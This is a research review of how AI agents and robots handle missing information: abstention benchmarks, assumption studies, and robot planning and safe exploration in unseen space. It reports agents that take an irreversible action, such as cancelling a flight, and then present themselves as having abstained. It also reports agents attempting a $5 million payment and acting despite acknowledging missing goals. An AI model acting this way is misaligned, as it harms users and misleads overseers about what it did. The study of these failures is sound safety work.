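The benchmark has 263 pairs in 42 simulated environments, and Liu and colleagues ran 17 models on all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 59.5% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%, a statistical tie. The average was 45.7%, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50%. All the models date from May 2026 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest models at the end of the year, especially since the newest models Zhao and colleagues tested behaved so differently.

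The top two models reached the same score in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 90.5% of the should-act tasks and 65.4% of the should-abstain tasks, while Opus 4.7 passed 76.5% and 79.0%. An agent that ignored the content of the tasks would have two pass rates that add up to 100%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's add up to 155.9% and Opus 4.7's to 155.5%, so they distinguish the two kinds of task about equally well, but Gemini 3.1 Pro leans more toward acting. Gemini 3 Flash leans further toward acting, with 91.7% and 43.6%, and its total of 135.3% indicates that it is also worse at telling the tasks apart. The comparison is rough because a model can fail a should-act task through incompetence as well as caution.

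Liu and colleagues divide the reasons to abstain into eight categories. In five, the agent can see the problem at the start from the request or the list of tools, while in the other three it can discover the problem only midway, by using the tools. The table gives the share of pairs passed, averaged across the 17 models' scores.

| Reason to abstain | When it becomes visible | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|
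| The agent lacks a necessary tool | At the start | 67% |
| A critical tool fails | Midway | 56% |
| A serious risk comes to light | Midway | 55% |
| The request omits a necessary detail | At the start | 51% |
| The requested action is ambiguous | At the start | 39% |
| The action has very high stakes | At the start | 36% |
| The user's constraints conflict | At the start | 33% |
| The evidence conflicts | Midway | 28% |

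Timing makes almost no difference. The categories visible at the start average 45% and those that emerge midway average 46%. The kind of problem matters much more. A failed tool usually returns an error, and an agent can see from the tool list that a tool is absent, but nothing comparable alerts it to conflicting evidence. In one task, a user asks for a briefing based on a file that should be the approved 2024 draft of a policy. The file's metadata gives the version as 2024, but the registry gives 2025. Each record looks normal on its own, so the agent has to compare them to see that it doesn't know which draft is approved.

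This explanation is incomplete, because models did fairly well when the request omitted a detail, even though nothing flags that omission either. In the three categories where the problem emerges partway through the task, 74% of the failures to abstain came after a tool had already returned the evidence that should have stopped the agent.

### Abstaining after the irreversible step

Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel an outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agent can check for the seat before or after cancelling. If there is no seat, the agent may report this in the same words either way, but the user still has a flight only if the agent checked first. If losing the flight has a penalty of 100 and checking first has a penalty of 1, checking first is better whenever the chance of finding no seat is above 1%.

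In one of the benchmark's flight tasks, the rebooking instructions contradict each other, which an agent could have noticed by reading the request. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. Liu and colleagues call it "post-hoc abstention" when an agent takes a critical action and then presents itself as having abstained. This happened in only 2.6% of all should-abstain runs, but it was more common for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, at 10.1% and 8.6% of the runs in which they were asked to change something.

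Liu and colleagues found no sign that agents demand better evidence when a mistake would be harder to undo. In theory they should, as in the earlier example where raising the hazard penalty lowered the break-even chance. The models declined or asked for clarification in 63% of should-abstain runs when the task would have changed stored data and in 62% when it only called for a report. In one should-abstain task, three models tried to send a $5 million payment, and only the low balance in the simulated account stopped them.

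Not every failure in this benchmark is dangerous. In 17.8% of should-abstain runs, the agent took no critical action but also didn't clearly decline or ask. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure because the user doesn't learn what went wrong. In a further 19.7%, the agent went ahead without any sign of abstaining. For readers who mainly care about damage, the relevant failure rate is therefore about a fifth, rather than the two fifths that the abstention score suggests. Giving partial credit for silent stops barely changes the models' ranking.

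The benchmark has other weaknesses. Language models wrote the tasks and environments, each model attempted each task only once, and GPT-5.4, one of the models under test, judged the final answers. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs and rated between 94% and 98% of them as well designed, so bad tasks are unlikely to explain the low scores.

### Assuming what a file contains

Agents also make assumptions about things they could easily have looked up. In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined 30 failed GPT-5-mini runs from each of two benchmarks: AppWorld, which simulates nine everyday apps, and ALFWorld, a household game. They checked whether the agent had the information it needed when it made the mistaken change.

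The agent had never obtained the information it needed in 11 of the 30 failures on AppWorld (37%) and 8 of 30 on ALFWorld (27%). In some cases, it found the right note or document but didn't open it, then wrote code for the format it expected. In another case, a user asked it to delete a payment card from several apps, and it deleted the card from one and assumed that no other app stored it. This is an optimistic default, although the agent may not have noticed that it was assuming anything.

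Acting against information the agent already had was about as common on AppWorld (10 of 30 failures) and much more common on ALFWorld (20 of 30). Telling an agent to look before it acts would not prevent these mistakes. The samples are small, and the 37% figure is compatible with a true share from about 22% to 54%. All of these figures are shares of failed runs, so they don't show how often an agent acts on an assumption that happens to be right.

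Jiang and colleagues built a check for both problems. Before any action that changes data, a second agent reviews what the first has already seen, looks up missing facts with read-only tools, and approves or rejects the action. Adding this check and a prompt that encourages the first agent to explore raised GPT-5-mini's success on AppWorld's harder tasks from 42.0% to 62.6%. Asking the model to refine its own proposed actions instead lowered its success on the easier tasks from 63.7% to 60.1%, plausibly because a model that reconsiders an action without looking anything up still has only its original assumption to go on.

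When only the user knows the missing fact, the agent can't look it up. It can ask, state an assumption and continue, or continue without mentioning the assumption. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared how 18 models handle this and other choices in 86 everyday tasks, with a language model playing the user. Most GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, with exceptions among the smaller ones. Qwen's and Google's models more often made an assumption without asking or mentioning it. If the assumption is unstated, a traveller who relies on public transport might book a hotel before discovering that the agent's plan requires a car.

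Stating an assumption is often a reasonable compromise when the output is advice, because the user can correct it before anything happens. It protects the user much less when the agent acts immediately. An agent can also avoid the assumption by covering several possibilities. When a parent asked how to limit a child's tablet use, Claude asked which device the child had, while GPT gave instructions for several devices. GPT's answer was longer, but it didn't depend on the missing fact.

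These habits seem hard to change by instruction, at least in small models. Song and colleagues told two Gemma 4 models to use their least common way of handling missing information. The larger, 31-billion-parameter model went from doing so in 1.6% of runs to 11.6%, and the smaller one did not change. An instruction to use many decorative symbols worked in more than 96% of runs for both. In Huang and colleagues' navigation game, models almost always followed an instruction not to assume anything, but the missing facts were all of one kind and the prompt identified them. A general instruction about missing information leaves the model to recognise each case.

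A model's description of its own habits is not a reliable substitute for observing its behavior. Across 14 models and 23 habits, the behavior a model described as typical of itself matched its most frequent behavior 51% of the time, compared with 33% for random answers.

### Noticing the gap and continuing anyway

An agent may notice that a fact is missing and continue anyway. Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *DUDE, WHERE'S MY STATE?*, gave models chains of 64 small calculations in which each step used the results of earlier ones, then hid some of those results. In one run, step 7 required the results of steps 1 and 5, but only step 5's result was still visible. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that step 1's result was not available and continued. Claude Haiku 4.5 listed the results it still had and submitted 3090, when the correct answer was 6392. GPT-5.6 also submitted 3090, without comment.

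Two models from different companies gave the same wrong number, which suggests that they handled the missing result in the same way. They may have counted it as zero, which would be the closed-world assumption again, but the traces don't show whether they did.

Mehrotra and colleagues present these as individual examples and do not report how often models admitted that an input was missing. The models also could not recover the missing results in these runs and were expected to give an answer at every step. The examples therefore show that a model can mention a gap and still produce a precise-looking number, but they do not show whether it would do so if it had an acceptable way to stop. A later section covers prompts that let an agent quit.

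The experiments give good evidence that the missing values caused the errors. In a related task, where models only had to recall stored values, restoring the missing value raised accuracy on the affected steps to 100% for all four models. Accuracy was 11.3% with nothing restored and 0% with an irrelevant value of the same length. Wrong guesses also caused later errors. In one chain of 64 calculations, 19 wrong answers came directly from missing inputs and another 26 came from correct arithmetic on earlier wrong answers, so checking the arithmetic in those later steps alone would reveal no error.

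Jingyu Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, give the rates that Mehrotra and colleagues do not, for a more extreme case in which the missing fact is the task itself. They took 400 points from the middle of household, science and shopping tasks, replaced the task description with "xxxx" and left everything else unchanged. The models could act or ask the user a question. GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 81% of responses in the household tasks, 37% in science and 95% in shopping. The other four models acted at least as often as GPT-5.6-Sol in science and more than 90% of the time in shopping.

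Some agents acted even after acknowledging that they lacked a fact they needed. In the shopping tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted 960 times and acknowledged in 920 of those cases that it lacked the user's requirements. A language model that reviewed the responses judged that all 920 actions depended on those requirements. In another example, Qwen3.5-Plus had just selected grey on a page selling curtains. It noted that nobody had stated the goal, inferred from its own selection that the user probably wanted grey, and bought the curtains.

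GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged that the fact was missing in under 3% of its actions, but it returned very little written reasoning, so the low rate is weak evidence that it failed to detect this.

The models asked much less often when the next step looked obvious. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when its recent actions suggested a specific next step, such as opening a cabinet it had just reached, but in only 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a place. Not all of these actions were mistakes, since opening a cabinet is harmless and may be sensible under many possible goals. That reasoning doesn't apply to completing a purchase, yet the models were even less likely to ask in that case.

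Jingyu Liu and colleagues suggest that training is partly responsible. A model that learns from recorded examples can often predict the next action from what has just happened, without using the goal. When they fine-tuned seven models on such examples, the models' attention to the task description generally fell. In most settings, later versions were also more likely to repeat the recorded action after the researchers changed the task so that the action was wrong. Having the model restate the task before acting did not solve the problem. One model correctly wrote that it had to put two phones in a safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

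Missing facts can also leave an agent doing nothing, which is different from the self-imposed restrictions discussed in a later section. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) reports trials in which the agent had to get facts from the particular parties who held them. The agent failed in 118 of 216 trials, and in 94 of those failures it never tried to change anything. When the same facts were available centrally, it failed 36 times under one arrangement and 56 under another, making no attempt in 10 and 27 of those failures, respectively.

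Most of this inaction probably happened because the agent failed to get an answer, not because it was being cautious. In 72 of the 118 failures, the agent had approached the right party but still had no record of the value it needed. A test that counted only wrongful actions would score these runs as safe.

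## How do robots plan through space their sensors have not covered?

Han and colleagues let each language model choose what to assume about a "?" cell. In a conventional robot, an engineer makes that choice in advance, and it has to work even if the robot is moving too fast to stop.

Many robots store their surroundings in an occupancy grid, a map of small cells, each with a probability of being occupied. In *Action-Aware Pro-Active Safe Exploration for Mobile Robot Mapping*, İşleyen, van de Molengraft and Arslan (2025) label a cell free if its probability is at or below a lower threshold, occupied if it is at or above an upper one, and unknown if it lies between them. With thresholds of 20% and 80%, the unknown cells include those that no sensor has covered, which usually start at 50%, and those with contradictory readings. The labels allow some risk, since a cell with a 15% chance of being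 occupied counts as free.

The boundary between free and unknown cells is called a frontier. A robot mapping a building typically drives to a frontier, looks past it and picks the next one. İşleyen and colleagues keep the robot's whole path inside the free cells, with a margin for its width, so it never has to enter an unknown cell to find out what is there.

### Two rules for the unknown cell

Under the free-space assumption, an optimistic default, a planner treats unknown cells as free and replans when a sensor finds an obstacle. The D* planners, which began with an algorithm Anthony Stentz published in 1994, made this practical by repairing the affected part of a path instead of searching the whole map again. According to *Guided Sampling-Based Motion Planning with Dynamics in Unknown Environments* (Khanal, Bui et al., 2023), most algorithms for navigating under uncertainty still treat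 unseen space as free.

Their own planner starts with every cell unknown. It plans a route to the goal around known obstacles, then the robot moves a little and scans again. If an unknown cell turns out to be occupied, or if the robot reaches the end of the plan, the planner replans from the robot's current position. It gives up after several failures in a row.

The opposite rule treats unknown cells as occupied, as GPT-5 did when it declared them "not passable" on Map 1. A small corridor shows what each rule can cost:

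```
S . . . ? ? G
. # # # # # .
. . . . . . .
```

Suppose the robot moves one cell at a time and can see only the neighbouring cells, but has an old map of every cell except the two unknown ones. Under the free-space assumption, it heads straight for G, which takes six moves if the corridor is open. If the second unknown cell is blocked, the robot finds out after four moves, goes back four and then takes the ten-move detour, for a total of 18. The optimistic rule takes fewer moves on average than taking the detour from the start if the chance of this blockage is below one third.

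A planner that treats unknown cells as occupied always takes the ten-move detour. If something also blocks the bottom row, the planner finds no path, even when both unknown cells are free. The robot can avoid this problem by driving up to the last cell it knows is free and looking. If the corridor is open, it could then reach G in six moves without entering a cell it had not seen. For a slow robot that sees each cell before entering it, the rules for treating unknown cells therefore affect where it goes but not whether it crashes.

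*FASTER* (Tordesillas, Lopez and colleagues, 2020) reports results for two versions of the same path-search algorithm in ten simulated forests. Each version got the drone to its goal in nine, but the cautious one, which treated unknown space as occupied, took much longer routes. Its successful flights averaged 156 metres, with a maximum of 268, compared with an average of 105 metres for the version that treated unknown space as free.

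### When replanning comes too late

A robot can move too fast to stop within the distance it sees. Its braking distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration, so a robot that moves at 4 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 4 metres to stop. If it can see only 3 metres of a narrow corridor and an obstacle stands just beyond that, it will hit the obstacle even if it brakes as soon as the obstacle comes into view. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, because every possible action leads to a collision. To stop within 3 metres, the robot must go no faster than about 3.5 metres per second.

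A planner that guarantees safety has to slow down before its sensors can show whether there is anything to avoid. The baseline planner in *Bayesian Learning for Safe High-Speed Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Richter, Vega-Brown and Roy, 2015) guarantees safety by treating every unknown cell as a possible obstacle and always keeping an emergency stop available within the space it has observed. It slows from 4 metres per second to 1 as it approaches a blind corner.

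Janson, Hu and Pavone (2018) worked out how much of this delay is unavoidable in *Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments*. They call a planner safe only if each of its actions is certain, not just 99.9% likely, to avoid a collision in every environment that fits what the robot has seen so far.

A robot with a complete map can aim for the cheapest collision-free route, but this is an unfair standard for a robot without one. Suppose a robot is crossing an empty hall and its braking distance at top speed is longer than its sensor range. The quickest route is to cross at top speed, but no safe planner can do that, because it can't tell that the hall is empty. Janson and colleagues' benchmark is therefore the lowest cost for a planner that secretly knows the true map but has to obey the safety constraints of one that knows only what its sensors have shown. This gives an ordering:

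cost with a full map ≤ benchmark ≤ cost of any safe planner

Any extra moves in the benchmark over the full-map plan come from having to stay safe without seeing everything, and any moves beyond the benchmark come from planning or guessing badly. In the corridor example with the second unknown cell blocked, the full-map plan and the benchmark both take ten moves. The optimistic robot takes 18, so all eight extra moves come from its wrong guess.

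Janson and colleagues prove that a safe planner can match the benchmark. The planner guesses what the unseen space contains and plans the best route as if the guess were true, but it never enters a state from which it couldn't avoid an obstacle in unseen space. It matches the benchmark if the guess is right, and if the guess is wrong, the robot loses time but doesn't crash. In their experiments, the planner assumed that unseen space was free, apart from short extensions of the walls it could already see. It thus chose a direction as if unseen space were mostly free, but limited its speed as if that space were occupied.

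The simulated vehicle also took blind corners wide, although nobody had programmed it to. On a wider approach, its sensors cover more of the next corridor, so it can drive faster and still stop. The proof assumes that nothing else moves, that the sensors make no errors and that the robot's position is known exactly.

A machine-learning model can supply the guess about unseen space, because the robot's safety doesn't depend on that guess. *Map-Predictive Motion Planning in Unknown Environments* (Elhafsi, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2019) uses a neural network trained to predict which unseen cells are occupied. The planner assigns a higher cost to routes through cells that are probably occupied, so a cell with a predicted 90% chance of being occupied costs about ten times as much as one predicted to be certainly free. It doesn't rule these routes out, because one wrong prediction could then block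 the only route to the goal. The part of the path that the robot drives stays within known free space.

### A fast plan with a backup

FASTER, the drone planner that Tordesillas and colleagues built, handles the two assumptions by computing two paths at every step. One replanning step works as follows:

1. The planner picks a starting point slightly ahead of the drone on its current path, which gives it time to compute while the drone keeps flying.
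2. It finds the shortest route from there to the goal, avoiding only known obstacles, and turns the first part of this route into a fast trajectory that may cross unknown space.
3. It finds where this trajectory first enters unknown space, then works back to the last point from which it estimates the drone can still brake in time.
4. From that point, it computes a backup trajectory that stays in known free space and ends in a stop.
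5. The drone commits to the fast trajectory up to the branching point, followed by the backup.

The drone usually has a new plan before it reaches the branching point, so it doesn't start braking. If the planner can't find a new pair of trajectories or takes too long, the drone stays on the old path and stops in space it has already seen to be free.

Planning through unknown space lets FASTER fly faster than a planner that considers only known space, which must end its main trajectory in a stop and so also slows down earlier in the flight. In one simulated corner, FASTER's speed over the next stretch of its path was 6.02 metres per second, compared with 5.06 for a planner confined to known free space. In the ten forests, FASTER took an average of 29 seconds, compared with 61 for the group's previous planner. Its real drones reached 7.8 metres per second.

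The backup matters most at high speed. Tordesillas and colleagues placed an obstacle just behind a corner and flew five simulated runs at each of three speed limits. With the backup, the drone never crashed. Without it, the drone crashed in none of the runs at 4 metres per second, three at 6 and all five at 8. Five runs at each speed is a small sample, but there is also a proof that the committed path never leaves free space, provided the map has no errors and nothing around the drone moves.

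The backup doesn't prevent wasted travel. In a simulated office, a drone using FASTER flew into a room near the end of its route and had to turn back. It flew 44 metres, compared with 41.5 for the older planner, but still finished about 30% sooner.

### Hidden road users

On a road, unseen space may contain a person or vehicle that is about to move. Planners that account for occlusion, where one object hides another from view, place an imaginary road user in the hidden area and choose a speed at which the car could stop if that road user were real.

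Suppose a car can see 20 metres of clear road before a bend, takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It can drive at up to 46 kilometres per hour and still stop before hitting a stationary car hidden around the bend. If the lane is narrow and the hidden car may be coming the other way at the same speed, each car has only 10 metres to stop, and the limit falls to 30 kilometres per hour.

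A parked van can hide a person about to step into the road. If the planner assumes that someone could appear directly in front of the car at any moment, no speed above zero is safe, so it has to assume a limit on how fast the hidden person can move. Suppose the person is 2 metres to the side of the car's path and the car must be stationary by the time they reach it. If they walk at 1 metre per second, the car can drive at 32 kilometres per hour, but if they move at 2 metres per second, it has to slow to 11. The guarantee does not cover a child who runs faster than the assumed limit. The conservative default still needs a prior, because someone has to decide which hidden road users are plausible.

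Stopping may not be safe either. Lütjens, Everett and How (2018) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* that slowing down can be dangerous on a highway. Safety proofs that rely on an emergency stop, such as FASTER's, assume that nothing will hit the stopped vehicle.

### Learning which corners are safe

Most corridors continue around the corner, so a robot that slows down at every corner usually wastes time. Richter and colleagues replaced the strict stopping rule with a learned estimate of collision probability. They trained it in simulation by placing a robot at random positions, picking one of its possible actions at random each time, and checking whether that action would make a crash unavoidable.

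The estimated collision probability combines similar training examples with a prior that counts as five imaginary examples. The prior puts the probability at zero if the robot can stop within the free space it sees, and above zero otherwise. Suppose four of the five imaginary examples are collisions when the robot can't stop within that space. In a familiar hallway with 100 similar training examples, one of them a collision, the estimate is (4 + 1)/(5 + 100), or about 5%, and the robot may keep its speed. In a forest with almost no similar examples, the estimate stays near 80% and the robot slows down.

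The robot thus becomes more cautious when it has less evidence, without needing to be told that its environment has changed. Richter and colleagues trained it on hallways and tested it on 25 random maps that also contained stretches of forest. It reached the goal on all 25 maps with the prior but on only 12% without it, because without the prior it accelerated to full speed among the trees.

In simulated hallways, the learned planner was about 80% faster than the baseline and did not crash once the collision penalty was high enough. It exceeded the baseline's stopping limit by an average of 5.75 metres, so it avoided crashes because the hallways resembled its training data, not because it could always have stopped.

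The 80% probably overstates how much a safety guarantee slows a robot, since the baseline was a short-sighted planner that lost some time by not planning how to see around the next corner. Janson and colleagues compared their own safe planner with Richter and colleagues' learned method in simulated hallways and found that the learned method could match the safe planner's travel time only by accepting a collision probability of roughly 5%.

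The learned planner also depends on four hand-written features: the distance to the nearest known obstacle, the average visible range ahead, the length of clear path ahead and the robot's speed. Richter and colleagues assume that an environment with different risks will look different in these features. A hospital corridor where staff leave trolleys just past the corners could have the same four values as an empty office corridor. The robot would then find many similar examples, give the prior almost no weight and take the corner too fast.

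### Falling back when a scene looks unfamiliar

Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, extended the idea to robots that steer by camera. One neural network predicts collisions from the image. Another, an autoencoder, checks whether the scene is familiar by compressing the image and reconstructing it. An autoencoder usually reconstructs images well if they resemble its training data and badly otherwise, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the scene is new. In that case, the robot ignores the collision predictions and reverts to a safe prior behavior.

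In familiar types of environment, the robot drove 50% faster than a safe baseline. The fallback also lets it collect training data safely in new places. According to Richter's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, the system can start with no training and gradually expand the range of environments it treats as familiar. The next section covers similar methods that let a learning agent enlarge a set of safe states.

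Richter and Roy write that they can deploy the system in arbitrary environments "without concern for whether it has received the appropriate training." This is true only if the fallback is safe wherever the robot uses it and the detector flags every scene in which the collision network makes a dangerous mistake. If the detector misses one, the fallback never starts and the robot drives at full speed on a bad prediction.

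Even a low miss rate adds up over many scenes. If 10% of scenes are unfamiliar and the detector misses 5% of those, the robot relies on the network in an unfamiliar scene in 0.5% of all scenes. Over 200 independent scenes, the chance of this happening at least once is about 63%. Not every miss causes a crash, but the system's safety now depends on a statistical error rate as well as braking distance.

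A stricter detector misses less but raises more false alarms. If it wrongly flags 20% of the distance in familiar buildings, the robot's 50% speed advantage shrinks to about 36%. The detector also responds to appearance rather than danger, so new wallpaper might trigger the fallback unnecessarily, and it might miss a freshly polished floor that doubles the braking distance because the floor looks familiar.

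### Uncertainty without a switch

Lütjens and colleagues object that switching to a safety controller is often abrupt, which makes the ride uncomfortable and the vehicle hard to predict. Their simulated robot gradually becomes more careful as it avoids a moving pedestrian. Five neural networks, each trained on a different sample of the data, predict the probability of a collision for every possible action. The robot queries each network 20 times with random parts switched off, which gives 100 predictions per action. If the predictions for an action vary widely, that action is probably unlike anything in the training data.

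For each action, the robot adds 200 times the variance of the predicted collision probabilities, 25 times their average and 2 times the estimated time to the goal, then chooses the action with the lowest total. Suppose two actions both have an average predicted collision probability of 10%, but the predictions for the first are all 10%, while half of those for the second are 0% and half are 20%. The disagreement adds 2 to the second action's total, the same as one extra unit of travel time, so the robot chooses the first action unless it would take more than one unit longer.

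Lütjens and colleagues tested this by corrupting the robot's observations in four ways not seen in training. The measure of disagreement rose from 0.36 on familiar data to between 0.82 and 2.41. When the researchers added noise or hid the pedestrian's position or velocity, the robot had fewer collisions than one that ignored uncertainty. When they randomly dropped observations, the two robots had similar numbers of collisions.

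The method failed to detect a different kind of change, in how pedestrians behave. After training with pedestrians who cooperate to avoid a collision, the robot met some who did not, and its uncertainty barely rose. Lütjens and colleagues had used an uncooperative pedestrian as their main example of something the robot should recognise as new. They suggest that the networks may have generalized well enough to cover this behavior, or that the uncertainty estimate was overconfident. In either case, someone who is not going to step aside can look just like someone who is, until it is too late to avoid a collision. Corrupted sensor data looks strange immediately, so success at detecting it is weak evidence that the robot would notice a change in how people behave.

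### Collisions that success rates hide

Many newer robots use large learned models that turn camera images and written directions into movements. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, October 2026) reports how often six such agents bump into things on 1,839 simulated indoor routes. Depending on the agent, between 38.5% and 56.8% of successful runs included at least one collision. OmniNav had the highest success rate and also the highest share of successful runs with a collision.

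The usual simulator setting hides much of the problem because it lets an agent slide along a wall after hitting it. When Pham and colleagues turned sliding off, success rates fell by 12 to 36 percentage points, with OmniNav's dropping from 67.5% to 31.4%. The simulator counts a collision when it cuts short a forward movement at the edge of the walkable area, so the figures don't measure how hard a real robot would hit a wall. Many of the obstacles were in plain view, so the results are weak evidence of what the agents assume about unseen space and better evidence that they need a separate safety check.

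Their own action scores would be a poor basis for that check. Pham and colleagues tested how well different signals separate decisions that lead to a collision within three steps from those that don't. Given one decision of each type, a signal based on depth images ranked the risky one higher 76% to 83% of the time, compared with 30% to 67% for signals from the agents' action scores. Chance is 50%. A record of where the agent had already got stuck did best, at 86% to 98%, but it can't predict the first collision at a new spot.

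Pham and colleagues built a guard that works without retraining the agent or reading its scores. It blocks a forward step if the same step has already failed or if the depth image shows less than 5 centimetres of clearance. It then turns the agent toward a clear direction, tries one step and returns control to the agent. CARE, a 2025 add-on for camera-based navigation models, also works without retraining and steers the robot away from nearby obstacles.

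With sliding off, the guard removed 62% to 98% of collision steps across five agents and raised their success rates by 7 to 29 points. Most of the additional successes came from agents that would otherwise have stayed stuck against an obstacle. With sliding on, success rates hardly changed, but more of the successes were collision-free.

Unlike FASTER's backup, the guard doesn't guarantee safety, because after three consecutive warnings from the depth check it lets the agent move so that it doesn't get trapped. Its information about the surroundings is also imperfect. For one agent, the guard raised the share of runs that succeeded without any collision from 29% to 39%. That share reached 61% when Pham and colleagues gave the guard the simulator's true map of walkable space.

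## How can a learning agent explore without an irreversible mistake?

The robots in the previous section had to find out where the obstacles were, but their engineers had already specified that hitting one is bad. A learning agent may also have to find out which actions do harm. In reinforcement learning, it usually does this by trying actions and adjusting to the rewards or penalties it receives. This doesn't work if a mistake ends the trial. A rover that drives into a crater it can't climb out of can't use what it learned there. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) add in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* that death often gives the agent no feedback, because the trial just stops.

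Many exploration algorithms make this worse by treating unfamiliar states optimistically. R-MAX, for example, adds a bonus equal to the highest possible reward to any action whose results it doesn't know well, so the agent heads for whatever it has rarely tried. The proofs that such methods explore efficiently assume that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and so recover from every mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that most physical systems would break long before they had explored much. For this reason, a novice pilot of a model helicopter at first stays low enough to land safely by switching the motor off.

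### A way home

Moldovan and Abbeel replaced the assumption with a constraint. The user sets a safety level, say 90%. The agent may follow an exploration plan only if it would have at least a 90% chance of getting back to its starting point, no matter when someone recalls it.

A learning agent must know, before it makes a move, which plan will bring it back. Suppose a rover can drop onto a ledge where the only way back is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a wrong turn is final. Although a way back exists, any plan the rover could choose has only a 50% chance of working, so it should stay off the ledge.

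A list of safe states and actions isn't enough, because the risk depends on how often the agent uses them. If an action has a 1% chance of trapping the rover each time, the rover has a 90.4% chance of getting home after ten uses and an 89.5% chance after eleven. A safety level of 90% therefore allows at most ten uses.

Checking this condition exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large problem. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check but rules out some safe plans. In one of their small examples, it overestimated the chance of failure by a factor of two.

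They tested the method on a simulated rover, using height data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The table shows how much the rover reduced uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured as a fall in entropy.

| Required chance of getting home | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Some caution therefore increased exploration, but among rovers with a requirement, those with looser ones learned more. With a 100% requirement, the rover could not explore safely at all. A version that planned with the average of its beliefs about the terrain, ignoring how uncertain they were, did as badly as the unrestricted rover even with a 98% requirement. All of these results come from one map.

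### Growing a set of safe states

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, turned the idea into a method that identifies safe states step by step. They assume that the agent knows where each move will take it but doesn't know each state's safety value, such as how firm the ground is, which must stay at or above a threshold.

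The agent can judge a place it has never visited only if nearby places are similar. Turchetta and colleagues therefore assume that the safety value changes by at most *L* per unit of distance. If the value at one state is at least *l*, then the value at a distance *d* from it is at least *l* − *L* × *d*. Each round of the method goes as follows:

1. From the measurements so far, the agent computes a range for the safety value of every state.
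2. It classifies a state as safe if the lower end of the range for some state in its current set, minus *L* times the distance, is at or above the threshold.
3. It adds a state to the set only if it can reach the state in one move and get back through states that it has classified as safe.
4. It looks for states in the set where a good reading would let it classify new states as safe, and picks the one with the widest range.
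5. It travels there by the shortest safe path and takes a measurement.

Suppose an agent stands in cell 0 of a row. The ground must have a firmness of at least 2, and firmness changes by at most 1 from one cell to the next.

| Where it measures | Reading | Lower bound | Cells newly shown to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 0 | 5.0 ± 0.5 | 4.5 | 1 and 2 |
| Cell 2 | 4.0 ± 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Cell 3 | 3.2 ± 0.5 | 2.7 | None |
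| Cell 3, many times | 3.2 ± 0.1 | 3.1 | 4 |
| Cell 4, many times | 2.5 ± 0.1 | 2.4 | None |

The agent follows a conservative default with an exact rule for when to drop it. It stops at cell 4 because even a perfect reading of 2.5 would show only that cell 5 has a firmness of at least 1.5. As a result, it will never find out whether cell 5 and everything beyond it are solid rock.

Now suppose the agent can drive down a step between cells 2 and 3 but not back up. Cell 3 is still firm enough, but the agent stays out because it couldn't get back. The requirement that the agent be able to return builds on Moldovan and Abbeel's work.

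Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, the agent never enters a state whose safety value is below the threshold. The agent also finds, to within a set tolerance, every state that any method could safely reach from the same start. The proof requires a correct limit on how fast the safety value changes, bounded measurement noise and a starting set that is safe.

In Turchetta and colleagues' Mars simulation, which covered an area of 120 by 70 metres, the agent explored more than 80% of the ground it could safely reach. Without the return condition, it quickly ended up with no safe path to its next target. Without the safety threshold, it drove over the edge of a crater and attempted too steep a slope. Turchetta and colleagues used narrower uncertainty ranges than the proof requires, because the required ranges made the agent very cautious. The test therefore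 shows that the method can work, but not that the guarantee held.

### When the smoothness assumption is wrong

If firmness in the example can change by as much as 3 from one cell to the next, the first reading shows only that cell 1 has a firmness of at least 1.5, and the agent should not move. An agent that wrongly assumes a limit of 1 will drive on to cell 2, which may be a bog. If the agent instead assumes a limit of 3 when the true limit is 1, it will stay in cell 0 forever.

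*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) measured both mistakes in SafeOpt, the algorithm that Turchetta and colleagues had extended. SafeOpt looks for the best setting of, for example, a robot's controller without testing an unsafe one. To compute its ranges, it needs an upper bound on the function's norm, which is larger for functions that vary more sharply. Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 functions with a norm of 10 and ran each version 10,000 times on every function.

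| Version | Runs with an unsafe test | Same, on the worst function | Runs that never got started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound of 2.5, too low | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% |
| Bound of 10, correct | 0% | 0% | 30.40% |
| Bound of 20, too high | 0% | 0% | 68.34% |
| Rule of thumb, no bound | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% |
| Limits on slope and noise only | 0% | 0% | 0.02% |

The versions with a bound were supposed to make an unsafe test in at most 1% of runs. The low bound met that target on average but missed it badly on the worst function, and someone with a single real machine can't know which function they have. The rule of thumb always sets the range at two standard deviations either side of the statistical model's estimate, without calculating how many the guarantee requires. Fiedler and colleagues list Turchetta and colleagues' Mars test among the work that relied on such a shortcut.

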